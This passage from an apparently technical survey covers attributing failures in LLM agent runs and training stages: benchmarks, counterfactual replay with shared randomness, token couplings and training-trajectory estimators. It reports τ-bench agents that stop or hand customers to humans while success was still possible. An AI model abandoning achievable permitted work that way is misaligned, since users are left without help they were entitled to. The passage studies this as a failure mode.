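The method that needs the least compute is to give the log to a language model and ask which step caused the failure. This involves no replay, so the model can only infer from the log what would have happened if the agent had acted differently.

The standard test is Who&When, a 2025 benchmark of 184 failed runs of multi-agent systems. Automatically generated systems produced 126 of the runs, and a hand-crafted system, whose logs have up to 130 steps, produced the other 58. Experts agreed on the responsible agent and the decisive step for each run. Shah reports that the best step-level accuracy in the original study was about 14%. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (Naagarajan and Streif, 2026) lists results of 25.5% for the automatically generated systems and 8.8% for the hand-crafted one. On the hand-crafted runs,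 always choosing the last step does better, at 12%.

Later methods give the model a more structured procedure. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Liao, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) introduces EMFA, in which a model first identifies which steps used information from which others, then follows those links back from the visible failure. It also looks for loops in which agents keep trying the same thing without progress. This leaves at most four candidate steps. In a final stage called counterfactual verification, the model judges, without rerunning anything, whether repairing each candidate would have prevented the failure.

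*Adaptive Influence Graphs for Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) also has a model reason over a graph of the run. The table compares step-level accuracy when the methods don't see the correct answer to the agent's task.

| Method | Automatically generated | Hand-crafted |
|---|---|---|
| Random step | 19.1% | 4.2% |
| Best fixed position (first or last step) | 16% | 12% |
| Step-by-step judging, 2025 baseline | 17.8% | 6.9% |
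| AgenTracer's trained model | 37.3% | 20.7% |
| Step-by-step judging with Opus-5 | 42.4% | 25.9% |
| EMFA with GPT-4o | 50.0% | 32.8% |
| Influence graphs with Opus-5 | 55.2% | 29.3% |

These are the best results on each part of the benchmark, and they are far above those of 2025. The differences between the leading methods are less certain, because there are only 58 hand-crafted runs and EMFA leads the influence graphs by two of them.

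Newer models help, as the two rows for step-by-step judging show, but larger ones aren't always better. In *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026), a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters found fewer decisive steps in the automatically generated runs than one with 0.5 billion. Finding the responsible agent is easier than finding the step. EMFA identified the agent in 66.7% of the automatically generated runs and 74.1% of the hand-crafted ones.

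Some of the remaining errors may be disagreements about the label. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) argues that a failure often has several plausible explanations, and it collects the reasoning of different annotators instead of a single answer. Naagarajan and Streif examined another collection of 143 agent runs and found that 81.1% contained more than one annotated error, with an average of about four, so a method can name a real error and still score zero.

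### Planted errors and natural failures

Shah's evidence comes from tests with planted errors, which give researchers a known cause to check against. Besides the two-mistake model, Shah used a three-step model in which only the middle step was decisive, and the latest-step rule found that step. These tests show that the calculations work when the causal structure is simple and known. They use no language model, so they don't show how often Causal Agent Replay finds the right step in a real agent's run.

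*Who&When Pro*, a successor to *Who&When*, replays the beginning of a real, successful agent run exactly, then injects a mistake. This produced 12,326 failed runs with known causes. In *RecordRoute*, Duan, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a simple ranking method on the words and character sequences in each step, and tested it on both injected and natural errors.

| Benchmark | Errors | Average candidates per run | Correct step |
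|---|---|---|---|
| Who&When Pro, text runs | Planted | 6 | 90.9% |
| CatchBench, Who&When runs | Natural | 9 | 37.5% |
| TraceElephant | Natural | 27 | 27.1% |

Planting explains only part of the gap. The natural runs are also longer, and the method had 6,257 planted failures to train on, compared with 126 and 218 natural ones. But planted errors also seem to leave traces that a method can detect without any analysis of why the run failed. The ranking method still found 86.8% of them when Duan and colleagues removed the task description and masked the content words. When they tested it on agent frameworks missing from its training data, it found 49.0%, about the same as always choosing the last step (49.4%).

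*Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) identifies one such trace. In the part of Who&When Pro that uses a text-game agent called ALFAgent, the injection leaves no written reasoning after the faulty step. Picking the last step with reasoning therefore finds the faulty step 99.7% of the time.

A planted error also guarantees that the run has a decisive step, but a natural failure may have none. Naagarajan and Streif replayed failed runs from τ-bench, where an agent serves simulated airline or shop customers and the final state of a database determines success. In each run, they looked for the first change to the database after which the correct actions could no longer reach the goal. Only 66 of 596 failures (11.1%) had such a step. In most of the others, the agent stopped or handed the customer to a human while success was still possible.

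A refund agent could fail by wrongly paying out or by giving up on a customer who is owed a refund. In the first case, an action is to blame. In the second, the goal may still have been achievable after every step, in which case the choice of decisive step is a convention. Naagarajan and Streif chose the point where the agent gave up.

This convention makes the last step a very good guess. In three groups of runs with many such omissions, it was correct for 67% to 96% of failures, more than any method they tested. When they kept only failures whose decisive step they could verify by replay, the accuracy of this guess fell to near chance. They therefore recommend reporting how much a method improves on always guessing the best fixed position.

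Judges can also score poorly because they define the decisive step differently from the definition used for the labels. On airline runs by an 8-billion-parameter agent, Mistral-Small-24B agreed with the labels 41% of the time. When Naagarajan and Streif told it to count the step where the agent gave up as decisive, agreement rose to 85%. For runs by a 70-billion-parameter agent, agreement rose from 5% to 31%.

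The share of failures with a verifiable decisive step ranged from 0% for one agent on the airline tasks to 87.4% for another on a newer telecoms benchmark. Accuracy on one collection of natural failures therefore does not reliably predict accuracy on another.

Replay can settle some of these cases, but only where researchers can restore the agent's environment. *Cost-Utility Alignment in LLM Agent Trajectories* (Liu and Li, 2026), a survey of agent costs and benefits, ranks replay above methods that only follow information through a run or use intermediate progress as a proxy. It notes that hidden state, irreversible actions and changing online services limit replay's precision. Shah's demonstrations avoid these problems by using simulated tools. A developer replaying the refund agent would likewise need a copy of the order database as it stood at each step, and a refund tool that doesn't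 issue real payments.

Researchers can also test a method on real failures by checking whether its diagnoses help the agent do better. Zhang and colleagues gave their trained model's explanations to three agent systems and let them try again over three rounds. They report gains of 4.8–14.2%, while a standard self-criticism method using GPT-4.1 sometimes made results worse. The explanations include general advice as well as a specific step, so part of the gain could come from the advice. Giving the agents similar advice about a randomly chosen step would show how much identifying the right step contributes.

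## Separating a step's own effect from later chance

When an agent redraws one step and continues, the new outcome depends on both the new action and chance in every later step. In the refund example, this made an irrelevant order lookup appear to matter as much as the decision to refund. Shah's latest-step rule works around the problem. *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions* (Mahale, 2026) instead reuses the original run's random draws in the later steps, a technique called common random numbers in simulation. Mahale tests it on a four-step chain with a known causal structure.

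### Three effects on a four-step chain

Every step in the chain has the value 0 or 1:

- $a_0$ is a coin flip that influences nothing.
- $a_1$ is a retrieval, and its result is also a coin flip.
- $a_2$ is another coin flip that influences nothing.
- $a_3$ is a tool call. It copies $a_1$ if a random number $u_3$ between 0 and 1 is below $q$, and takes the opposite value otherwise.

The outcome is

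$$y = w\,a_1 + (1-w)\,a_3$$

so the retrieval acts directly with weight $w$ and through the tool call with weight $1-w$. Mahale sets $q = 0.9$ and $w = 0.5$. In the logged run the four values are 0, 1, 1 and 1, and $u_3$ is 0.77. The tool call therefore copied the retrieval, and the outcome was 1.

To measure the effect of step $k$, the experimenter redraws it from the same model with the same history, which gives $a'_k$, and compares the average new outcome with the logged one. Three versions of this effect differ in how they treat the later steps:

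$$\text{TE}_{\text{fresh}}(k) = E\big[Y \mid do(a_k = a'_k),\ \text{new random draws after } k\big] - y_{\text{logged}}$$

$$\text{TE}_{\text{CRN}}(k) = E\big[Y \mid do(a_k = a'_k),\ \text{logged random draws after } k\big] - y_{\text{logged}}$$

$$\text{DE}(k) = E\big[Y \mid do(a_k = a'_k),\ \text{logged actions after } k\big] - y_{\text{logged}}$$

For the retrieval, half of the new draws give 1 and half give 0:

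- **Fresh randomness.** The tool call copies the new value 90% of the time. Both $a_1$ and $a_3$ average 0.5, so the outcome averages 0.5 and the effect is −0.50.
- **Common random numbers.** The tool call reuses 0.77, so it always copies. The outcome is 1 or 0, and the effect is again −0.50.
- **Later steps pinned.** The tool call stays at 1, so the outcome is 1 or 0.5. It averages 0.75, and the direct effect is −0.25.

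The indirect effect, which travels through the tool call, is $\text{TE}_{\text{CRN}} - \text{DE}$, or −0.25. The same calculations for every step give:

| Step | Fresh randomness | Common random numbers | Direct | Indirect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $a_0$, irrelevant | −0.50 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| $a_1$, retrieval | −0.50 | −0.50 | −0.25 | −0.25 |
| $a_2$, irrelevant | −0.05 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| $a_3$, tool call | −0.05 | −0.05 | −0.05 | 0 |

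With fresh randomness, $a_0$ scores as high as the retrieval because the agent repeats the retrieval after $a_0$. Mahale proves that these two scores are equal on every run of this chain, and that the scores of $a_2$ and the tool call are equal too. No threshold on effect size can therefore separate the irrelevant step from the relevant one in either pair. With common random numbers, the irrelevant steps $a_0$ and $a_2$ both score exactly zero.

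In all 60 simulated runs, the latest-step rule selected the tool call, but under common random numbers the retrieval had the largest effect in 52 of them. Mahale doesn't count this disagreement against either method. The latest-step rule is meant to find the point at which the outcome became settled, and the comparison under common random numbers is meant to find the step whose own action most affected the outcome.

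### When the decisive step scores zero

If $u_3$ had been 0.95, the tool call would have had the opposite value to the retrieval, the logged values would have been 0, 1, 1 and 0, and the outcome would have been 0.5. If we then change the retrieval to 0 and keep $u_3$ at 0.95, the tool call changes to 1 and the outcome is still 0.5.

| Step | Fresh randomness | Common random numbers | Direct | Indirect |
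|---|---|---|---|---|
| $a_0$, irrelevant | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| $a_1$, retrieval | 0 | 0 | −0.25 | +0.25 |
| $a_2$, irrelevant | +0.45 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| $a_3$, tool call | +0.45 | +0.45 | +0.45 | 0 |

When $u_3$ is at least 0.9, which happens in one run in ten, the retrieval's direct and indirect effects cancel exactly, so more simulations would not reveal them. This cancellation accounts for the eight runs out of 60 in which the retrieval did not have the largest effect.

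The effect is exactly zero only when the weights are equal, and Mahale found no exact zeros at five other values of $w$. Partial cancellation is more common. With $w = 0.4$ and the same unlucky draw, the retrieval's effect is +0.10, compared with −0.50 in an ordinary run, so both its size and sign would be misleading.

Under common random numbers an irrelevant step always scores zero, but a relevant step can also score zero if the agent no longer has any choice there. If $q = 1$, the tool call always copies the retrieval, so redrawing it never changes anything and all three of its effects are zero. Mahale therefore recommends reporting how often the redrawn action differed from the logged one.

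### Comparing two averages

Estimates that use fresh randomness are poor here partly because they compare an average over many new runs with a single logged outcome. An experimenter can replace the logged outcome with a second average, taken over runs that keep the step's logged action and redraw everything after it. Bogdan and colleagues did this for sentences in a chain of thought.

On Mahale's chain, this gives both irrelevant steps an effect of zero without sharing random draws. For $a_0$, the average is 0.5 whether the logged value is kept or redrawn. For the retrieval, redrawing the logged value of 1 lowers the average from 0.95 to 0.50, an effect of −0.45. This effect is the same when the logged $u_3$ is 0.95, so it no longer disappears in one run out of ten.

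The two-average comparison estimates how much an action changes the outcome on average, given the history so far, which is usually what a developer needs to improve the agent. Applying common random numbers to one logged run estimates what would have happened in that run with a different action but the same luck. This is closer to what a person refused a loan might ask.

Sharing random draws can also make the two-average comparison cheaper. If $Y$ and $Y'$ are the outcomes with the logged and the redrawn action, then

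$$\text{Var}(Y - Y') = \text{Var}(Y) + \text{Var}(Y') - 2\,\text{Cov}(Y, Y')$$

The outcomes of independent runs have zero covariance. Runs that use the same random draws tend to succeed or fail together, which makes the covariance positive and the difference between their outcomes less noisy.

### Pinned steps and shares above one

The experimenter measures the retrieval's direct effect in the original run by holding the tool call at 1 even when the new retrieval is 0. With a retrieval of 0, the agent would choose that tool call only 10% of the time, so the resulting run combines actions that rarely occur together.

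Averaging over all draws hides how improbable the pinned action becomes when the retrieval changes. The action has a probability of 90% when the retrieval stays at 1 and 10% when it changes to 0, but the average is 50% whatever the value of $q$. In Mahale's simulations with $q = 0.99$, the probability after a changed retrieval fell to 1.0%. The more reliably a later step follows an earlier one, the less natural it is to pin the later step. Mahale therefore reports the probability separately for changed and unchanged draws, and treats the indirect effect as a bound rather than a precise estimate when the probability for changed draws is low.

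Dividing the indirect effect by the total effect seems to give the share of a step's influence that passes through later steps. In the original run that share is 0.25/0.50, or one half. But it can exceed one when the direct and indirect effects have opposite signs. Take the same logged actions, with $w = 0.2$ and a minus sign in the outcome:

$$y = 0.2\,a_1 - 0.8\,a_3$$

The logged outcome is now −0.6, and the retrieval's effects are:

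- **Total effect with common random numbers.** The tool call copies the new retrieval, so the outcome is −0.6 or 0. The average is −0.3, and the effect is +0.30.
- **Direct effect.** The tool call stays at 1, so the outcome is −0.6 or −0.8. The average is −0.7, and the effect is −0.10.
- **Indirect effect.** This is 0.30 − (−0.10) = +0.40.

The share is 0.40/0.30, or 4/3. Statisticians call this inconsistent mediation, and Mahale credits MacKinnon and colleagues with describing the unstable ratio in 1995. Inconsistent mediation could arise in an agent when a retrieved document supports approving an application but also prompts a later check to raise a warning.

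A step that acts only through later steps has a share of exactly 1, so a ranking by share would place the document above it. Mahale had planned to use such a ranking in a preregistered experiment but noticed the problem before collecting data. The revised rule is to compute a share only if the direct effect has the same sign as the total effect and is no larger than it, and to report how many steps this excludes.

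### Sharing luck between different texts

A language model chooses each token from a large vocabulary, and changing a step changes the probabilities of the tokens that follow. Researchers then need a rule, called a coupling, for what it means to use "the same luck" with two different distributions. How far apart the distributions $p$ and $p'$ are can be measured by their total variation distance:

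$$\text{TV}(p,p') = \tfrac12 \sum_i |p_i - p'_i|$$

*Coupling without Communication and Drafter-Invariant Speculative Decoding* (Daliri, Musco and Suresh, 2024) gives a small example with three possible tokens, A, B and C. One run assigns them probabilities of 1/2, 1/2 and 0, and the other assigns each 1/3, so the distance between the two distributions is 1/3.

| Coupling | Both runs choose the same token | What the altered run needs |
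|---|---|---|
| Independent draws | 33% | Nothing from the original run |
| One shared number | 50% | The original random number |
| Shared Gumbel noise | 67% | One original random number per token in the vocabulary |
| Maximal coupling | 67% | The original token and both distributions |

Both runs can share one random number between 0 and 1. Each token occupies a stretch of that interval as long as its probability, and each run chooses the token whose stretch contains the number. This often fails to make the runs choose the same token, because a change in one token's probability moves the boundaries of all the tokens after it in the interval.

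Maximal coupling starts from the token $i$ that the original run chose, which had probability $p_i$ in that run and has probability $p'_i$ in the altered run. The altered run keeps this token with probability $\min(1, p'_i/p_i)$. Otherwise it draws from the tokens that have become more probable, in proportion to their gains. For example, if the original token was A, its probability has fallen to two-thirds of what it was, and only C has gained, then the altered run keeps A two-thirds of the time and otherwise switches to C. Overall, the two runs choose the same token with probability $1-\text{TV}$, where TV is the total variation distance between their next-token distributions. No other coupling makes them agree more often.

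Mahale compared maximal coupling with one shared number on artificial distributions. At a distance of 0.18, maximal coupling agreed 82% of the time for every vocabulary size. With one shared number, agreement fell from 63% with a vocabulary of 32 tokens to 0.44% with 100,000. These lower figures also depend on how Mahale constructed the distributions, so they don't predict agreement in a real model.

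Gumbel noise is a practical alternative. For each token $i$, the sampler turns a random number $u_i$ into $G_i = -\ln(-\ln u_i)$ and chooses the token with the highest value of $\ln p_i + G_i$. This reproduces the model's probabilities exactly, and the altered run can reuse the original noise without needing the original distribution. Daliri and colleagues prove that, for any vocabulary size, the two runs choose the same token with probability at least $(1-\text{TV})/(1+\text{TV})$. At a TV distance of 0.18, this lower bound is 69%.

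The choice of coupling also affects which token the altered run produces when the two runs differ. If the original run chose A, using one shared number sometimes switches the altered run to B, even though A and B lost probability in the same proportion and nothing about the change favours B over A. Gumbel noise switches it only to C. Chatzi, Corvelo Benz and colleagues (2024) favour Gumbel noise for this reason in *Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models*.

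This is still an assumption about the sampler, because the model's probabilities are compatible with either rule. Common samplers that exclude unlikely tokens can also break the property Chatzi and colleagues rely on. *Abstract Counterfactuals for Language Model Agents* (2025) adds that Gumbel noise always makes the originally chosen token more likely in the altered run than the new distribution alone would. In the example, A has a probability of 1/3 under the new distribution but 2/3 once we know the original run chose it.

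Even small differences add up over a long text. If the distance is at most 0.001 at each of 500 tokens, shared Gumbel noise keeps the whole text identical with probability at least 37%. If the distance is 0.01, the guaranteed probability falls below 0.01%.

Once the texts differ in length, reusing a random seed doesn't keep the draws aligned, because one extra token shifts every draw after it. *Same Luck, Different Choice* (Surio, Engel and colleagues, 2026) solves this by generating the noise for each token from its episode, turn, line and position within the line, so the draws line up again at the next line or turn. Random events in the environment need similar treatment. *Luck Is Not Skill* (Sakib, 2026) determines simulated tool failures from the tool, the record it accesses and the number of earlier attempts, so the order of the agent's other calls doesn't affect whether a call fails.

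### Why temperature zero does not make replay exact

Chance can still affect a model's output at temperature 0, even though no tokens are drawn at random. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a 2025 post from the AI company Thinking Machines, reports 80 different outputs when Qwen3-235B answered the same prompt about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at this setting. All the answers had the same first 102 tokens, and then 992 gave his birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City".

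The rounding errors that make hosted models' outputs vary depend on the order of the arithmetic. On a computer, adding 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracting 10²⁰ gives 0, while doing the subtraction first gives 0.1. This order changes with the number of requests that a server processes together in a batch. The same batch always gives the same result, but a user can't control how busy the server is. When two tokens are almost equally probable, a rounding difference can change which one has the higher probability.

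Thinking Machines rewrote the relevant routines so that batch size no longer affected the order of arithmetic operations. After that, all 1,000 answers were identical. In a speed test on a smaller model, the improved version took 42 seconds for a job that normally took 26. Results can still change with a different GPU or software version.

Agents have more opportunities to diverge. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (*On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, 2026) ran coding agents ten times on each of 500 tasks. At temperature 0, one agent based on Qwen3-32B solved between 19.8% and 25.2% of the tasks per run. Across the study, repeated runs often diverged within the first few percent of their tokens. Besides rounding, tools and their timing may have contributed.

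Mahale's rule is therefore not to report any effect smaller than the variation between replays without an intervention.

### What a log must record

Mahale derives a list of requirements from what the three effects need. The main ones are:

- **Order and type of steps.** The log identifies the run, each step's place in it, the step whose output it used, and whether it was a model call, tool call, retrieval, memory operation or branch.
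- **Inputs and outputs.** These include any outside data a tool read, and when it read them.
- **The rule that scores the outcome.** It should not call a model, because the model's own variation would enter every effect.
- **A key for every random draw.** The key depends only on the run, the step and the repeat number, and never on the order of calls.
- **Token probabilities at each draw.** Maximal coupling needs them, and Mahale considers them the most expensive item.
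- **The model and serving system.** This means the model version, numerical precision, software, GPU type and whether batch size affects results.
- **Side effects of each tool.** A replay has to refuse to repeat a real payment, and the log has to show that it refused.

Where several companies each run part of an agent, they also need a common identifier to put the whole run back together.

Mahale says the keys add no overhead if they are designed in from the start but are impossible to add afterwards. Chatzi and colleagues store the state of the random number generator at each token, which takes far less space than storing a noise value for every word in the vocabulary. For cases where neither the keys nor the generator states were saved, *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models* (2024) shows how to infer noise that could have produced the observed text. Many noise values fit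 the same text, so this gives a range of possible alternatives rather than the one the original noise would have produced. Coupling with Gumbel noise also doesn't require storing token probabilities.

*Article 12* of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to log events automatically. It sets minimum log contents only for remote biometric identification, and these don't include random draws. *Article 19* requires providers to keep the logs they control for at least six months. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* postponed both requirements to 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses in the Act's Annex III and to 2 August 2028 for systems covered by the product laws in Annex I.

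### Tests on language models

Mahale checked the three effects only on synthetic chains and the couplings only on artificial distributions. The preregistered experiment would compare the steps that look important in ordinary monitoring records with those that have large causal effects, but Mahale has not run it because no suitable live system was available. The chain shows that the measures can fail in these ways, but not how often they do in real agents.

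Surio and colleagues ran the closest test on real agents, using shared noise to train Qwen2.5 models to answer questions with a search tool. The document collection and scoring were fixed, so only the model's sampling was random. For a chosen turn, they sampled an alternative action, reused the original noise in all later turns and compared the outcome with the original one. The difference between the two outcomes, averaged over the noise, estimates the same quantity as the two-average comparison.

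They checked 1,036 decisions by the 3-billion-parameter model against reference effects, each based on 128 runs. The table shows how often each method got the direction of an effect wrong, counting only reference effects of at least 5 percentage points. The correlation is between the outcomes of the paired runs.

| Random draws in later turns | Correlation | Wrong direction |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.02 | 20.4% |
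| One seed for the whole episode | 0.29 | 14.8% |
| Noise tied to turn, line and position | 0.57 | 6.9% |

With 128 runs, the reference effects can be off by about 4 percentage points, so some errors near the cutoff may not be real. This affects all three rows, but the gap between them is large. Comparing one seed with position-based noise also shows that alignment matters in practice.

Sharing noise helped most with small effects. The correlation was 0.72 for decisions that changed the chance of success by less than 5 percentage points, and 0.21 for those that changed it by more than 40. An action with a large effect sends the agent into a different situation, where the same noise produces different choices. When the researchers randomly replaced 30% of the retrieved passages, the average correlation fell to 0.36. A lower correlation means that sharing saves fewer runs, but the estimate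 remains correct on average.

These agents made at most four searches per question, and Surio and colleagues left the study of agents that make dozens of tool calls to future work. They also measured only total effects, so their results don't show whether pinning later steps gives sensible direct effects in a language model.

Shared noise also helps compare whole models. *Evaluation of Large Language Models via Coupled Token Generation* (2025) found that benchmark comparisons between Llama, Mistral and Qwen models needed up to 75% fewer samples to reach the same conclusions when the models shared their random draws.

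Sharing random events between attempts can reduce the variance of a comparison without reducing the variance of quantities computed from it. In a small mathematical example from Sakib, sharing reduced the variance of the difference between rewards by 9% but more than doubled the variance of the resulting training update. Sakib also trained a 2-billion-parameter agent by comparing several attempts at each task, with the same simulated tool failures or grading errors in every attempt. Here, sharing reduced the variance of the updates at all eight checkpoints that Sakib measured, but the training runs missed both preregistered targets for faster learning.

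## Estimating the effect of a stage of training

Developers usually train a model in stages, such as pretraining on general text and then fine-tuning on a narrower task. If the finished model has a fault, they may want to know which stage caused it. Training is also a trajectory, whose state consists of the model's weights and whatever the optimiser stores from earlier steps. Each batch of data updates that state. The effect of a stage is the difference between the finished model and the one the same process would have produced without that stage.

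### The run that skips the stage

Zhang, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Who Gets Credit or Blame?*, write this as a formula. Let $\theta_K$ be the weights after all $K$ steps, and $\theta_K(0_S)$ the weights if the steps in stage $S$ had left the state unchanged. Let $\gamma(x,\theta)$ measure performance on an input $x$, for example the log-probability of the correct answer. The effect of the stage is

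$$\tau_S = \gamma(x,\theta_K) - \gamma(x,\theta_K(0_S))$$

Changing one stage of training and then running every later stage from the resulting weights estimates a total effect. This includes any effect the stage has by changing what the model learns in a later stage, which may be its whole effect. *MathaMAGICal* (Lee, Pokhrel and colleagues, 2026) compares two 86-million-parameter models, one pretrained on code and the other on web text. After the same 800 steps of arithmetic training, the model pretrained on code solved 130 of 200 test problems and the other solved 26. Before the arithmetic training, neither model solved any.

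The definition leaves some choices open, such as whether the learning-rate schedule advances during the skipped steps. Zhang and colleagues let it advance when they skip a few faulty batches, but when they skip a whole stage, they start the next one from the earlier checkpoint with a fresh optimiser and schedule. Such choices can change the answer. In *Which Influence Are We Estimating?*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) ranked a small image classifier's training examples by the effect of removing each one and by the effect of giving it extra weight. The two rankings differed even when they computed both effects exactly.

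The direct way to measure a stage's effect is to retrain the model without that stage. In *Learned, Then Lost*, Speck and Shepard (2026) did something similar for a single row of text in one batch. They trained 32 124-million-parameter GPT-2 models at 9.8 hours per run, or about 314 hours in total. A developer who doesn't know where a problem began would need a new run for every candidate stage, and even one rerun of a large language model is usually too expensive.

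### Following a skipped step to the end of training

Zhang and colleagues estimate the effect from a record of the original run. Their update rule is stochastic gradient descent (SGD) with momentum and weight decay:

$$v_{k+1} = \mu v_k + G_k + \lambda\theta_k, \qquad \theta_{k+1} = \theta_k - \eta_k v_{k+1}$$

Here $G_k$ is the average gradient of the loss on the batch and $\eta_k$ is the learning rate. Momentum $\mu$ carries over part of the previous update, and weight decay $\lambda$ pulls the weights towards zero.

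If the run had skipped only step $t$, the difference between the two states just afterwards would be the update itself, which the record contains. From then on, both runs see the same batches but start from different states. The estimator assumes that the difference $\hat w$ changes linearly, using derivatives from the original run:

$$\hat w_{k+1} = M_k \hat w_k, \qquad M_k = \begin{pmatrix} I - \eta_k(H_k+\lambda I) & -\eta_k\mu I \\ H_k + \lambda I & \mu I\end{pmatrix}$$

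$H_k$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss. The product over training steps is the Jacobian product from recurrent networks, with a training step in place of an update to the hidden state. The estimator then multiplies the final difference in weights by the gradient of $\gamma$, much as attribution patching does for activations. It adds up the effects of individual steps to get the effect of a stage. The propagated differences don't depend on the test input, so a developer can compute them once and reuse them for any question about the model.

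Suppose a model has one weight $\theta$, the loss is $\theta^2/2$, the learning rate is 0.1, and there is no momentum or weight decay. Each step multiplies the weight by 0.9, so three steps take it from 1 to 0.9, then 0.81, then 0.729. Without the first step it would end at 0.81, so that step's effect on the final weight is −0.081. The estimator starts with the first update, −0.1, and multiplies it by 0.9 twice, which gives exactly −0.081.

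Adding up single-step effects gives the wrong answer when the stage has more than one step. Without the first two steps, the weight would end at 0.9, so their joint effect is −0.171. The two single-step effects add up to −0.162, because each is measured with the other step still in place, and that step partly makes up for the missing one. The shortfall grows with the length of the stage. Ten steps from the same start move the weight by 0.65, but the sum is 0.39. Fifty steps move it by 0.99, but the sum is only 0.03, because removing any one step barely changes the final weight.

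This example exaggerates the problem because every step pulls towards the same fixed point. A simple remedy is to take the total change over the stage and propagate it through only the later steps. In the three-step example, this gives the correct answer, (−0.1 − 0.09) × 0.9 = −0.171.

### How errors grow over the remaining steps

Zhang and colleagues prove a limit on the estimation error:

$$\text{error} \le \tfrac12\, C D^2\, e^{2n\eta\Lambda}$$

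$D$ is the combined size of the stage's updates, $\eta$ is the highest learning rate, $\Lambda$ describes how unstable training is, and $n$ is the number of steps from the start of the stage to the end of training. $C$ is the sum of two parts. One grows with $n$ and depends on how quickly the curvature of the loss changes, and the other depends on the curvature of the outcome.

The proof uses the version that propagates the stage's total change, so the error bound doesn't apply to the sum of single-step effects. In the three-step example, the bound is zero because the loss has constant curvature and the outcome is the weight itself, but the sum is off by 0.009.

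Late stages are easier because the exponential has fewer steps over which to grow. If $\eta\Lambda$ is 0.01, the difference between the two runs can grow by about 1% at each step, a factor of $e^{0.01}$. This compounds to a factor of about 2.7 over 100 steps and about 22,000 over 1,000. The error limit contains the square of this factor, which is about 7.4 after 100 steps and 485 million after 1,000.

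Real runs don't have to reach this worst case. In *The Butterfly Effect*, Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025) trained pairs of identical image classifiers with all randomness fixed and slightly altered one of each pair. Changing a single weight at the start led the runs to different solutions, while equally small changes 0.5% of the way through training had much less effect. The distance between the runs did not grow exponentially. Fine-tuning was generally more stable than training from scratch, though longer pretraining sometimes made language models less stable.

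Speck and Shepard also saw the effect of a change grow and then decay. They changed one row of training data at step 200 of 9,536. The difference in training loss between the altered and unaltered runs grew about 100-fold between steps 210 and 300, then shrank roughly tenfold by the end. The two runs' final weights were 44% as far apart as those of two runs with different random seeds. Fifty steps after the change, the altered model was measurably better at predicting the inserted passage, but by the end of training they could no longer detect this improvement. A row of random characters moved the weights about as far as a row of fluent prose, so the distance between two models' weights is a poor measure of what a stage taught.

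Lee and colleagues saw compounding in the estimates themselves. They computed the exact gradient of the final loss with respect to the weight given to each block of training text, working backwards through the run. The gradient grew by 0.4–0.5% per step. At 0.45% per step, it would grow by a factor of about $10^{59}$ over the full 30,518 steps, more than standard 32-bit numbers can hold, and 44.7% of the scores overflowed. Capping the gradient prevented the overflow, but the scores still correlated with the results of retraining at only 0.17–0.22, which is near chance.

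Predictions were much better for short stretches of training. The table shows the correlation between predicted and actual effects of removing 1% of the blocks, for the 86-million-parameter model with 256 blocks per step.

| Steps covered | Correlation with retraining |
|---|---|
| 100 | 0.57 to 0.94 |
| 200 | 0.28 |
| 400 | −0.08 |

In a model with 152 million parameters, four 100-step stretches of training had median correlations of 0.86–0.99. Removing 1% of a stretch is a far smaller change than skipping all of it, so these correlations are an optimistic guide to stage effects.

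The accuracy of these estimates also depends on the learning rate and the optimiser. Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?*, predicted the effect of removing one example from one step. For Llama 3.2-1B, they used a formula matched to AdamW, the optimiser used to train the model. The correlation between their predictions and the results of retraining rose from 0.28 to 0.67 as they lowered the learning rate from 0.000006 to 0.0000005. A formula for plain SGD reached only 0.16–0.33. Zhang and colleagues' matrix includes momentum but not AdamW's separate scaling of each weight's updates, so it would need a similar extension for most language models.

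### Comparing stage estimates with retraining

Zhang and colleagues first tested their method on handwritten digits. They trained a small network without any 4s, except for one that they inserted at step 30. That step had the highest estimated effect on recognising 4s and a slightly negative estimated effect on recognising a 9, which looks similar. Across five tests on digits, the estimates had an average correlation of 0.946 with the results of retraining.

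They then trained larger models in three stages, each on different data, and retrained them with one stage skipped.

| Task | Stage 1 | Stage 2 | Stage 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hair colour in photographs | 0.55 | 0.70 | 0.84 |
| Toxicity of online comments | 0.86 | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| Enlarged hearts in chest X-rays | 0.93 | 0.98 | 0.74 |

In eight of these nine cases, the correlation was higher than with an earlier method that the researchers had adapted from single examples to stages. The estimates became steadily more accurate towards later stages only for the photographs. For the X-rays, they were least accurate for the last stage, so accuracy does not depend only on the number of remaining steps.

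These correlations compare test inputs within one stage. They show whether the method identifies which inputs the stage helped most, but estimates ten times too small for every input would still have a correlation of 1. The summed estimate for the fifty-step example has this kind of error. High correlations in the table therefore don't establish that the method can identify which *stage* is most responsible.

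Another experiment comes closer to testing that. In the photographs, hair colour correlates with gender, so a model may learn to use gender as a shortcut. The researchers divided training into ten stages and estimated how much each one helped the model predict gender. Retraining without the two highest-scoring stages lowered the log-likelihood of the gender label by 0.113, and retraining without the lowest-scoring one raised it by 0.086. Less training can't explain both changes, because they go in opposite directions. The comment classifier gave a similar result for words about race, gender and religion.

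The estimates also take a lot of computation. For a 34-layer image network and 8,000 images, ordinary training took 907 seconds. Training while recording the necessary data took 5,538 seconds, and computing the effects took another 1,610. The extra time is enough for almost seven ordinary runs, so retraining would be quicker if there were only three stages to assess. When the researchers fine-tuned only small added matrices in a 410-million-parameter language model, the extra time was enough for about 1.6 runs. The method makes most sense when there are many candidate stages, or when every step is a candidate.

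### One run or the average run

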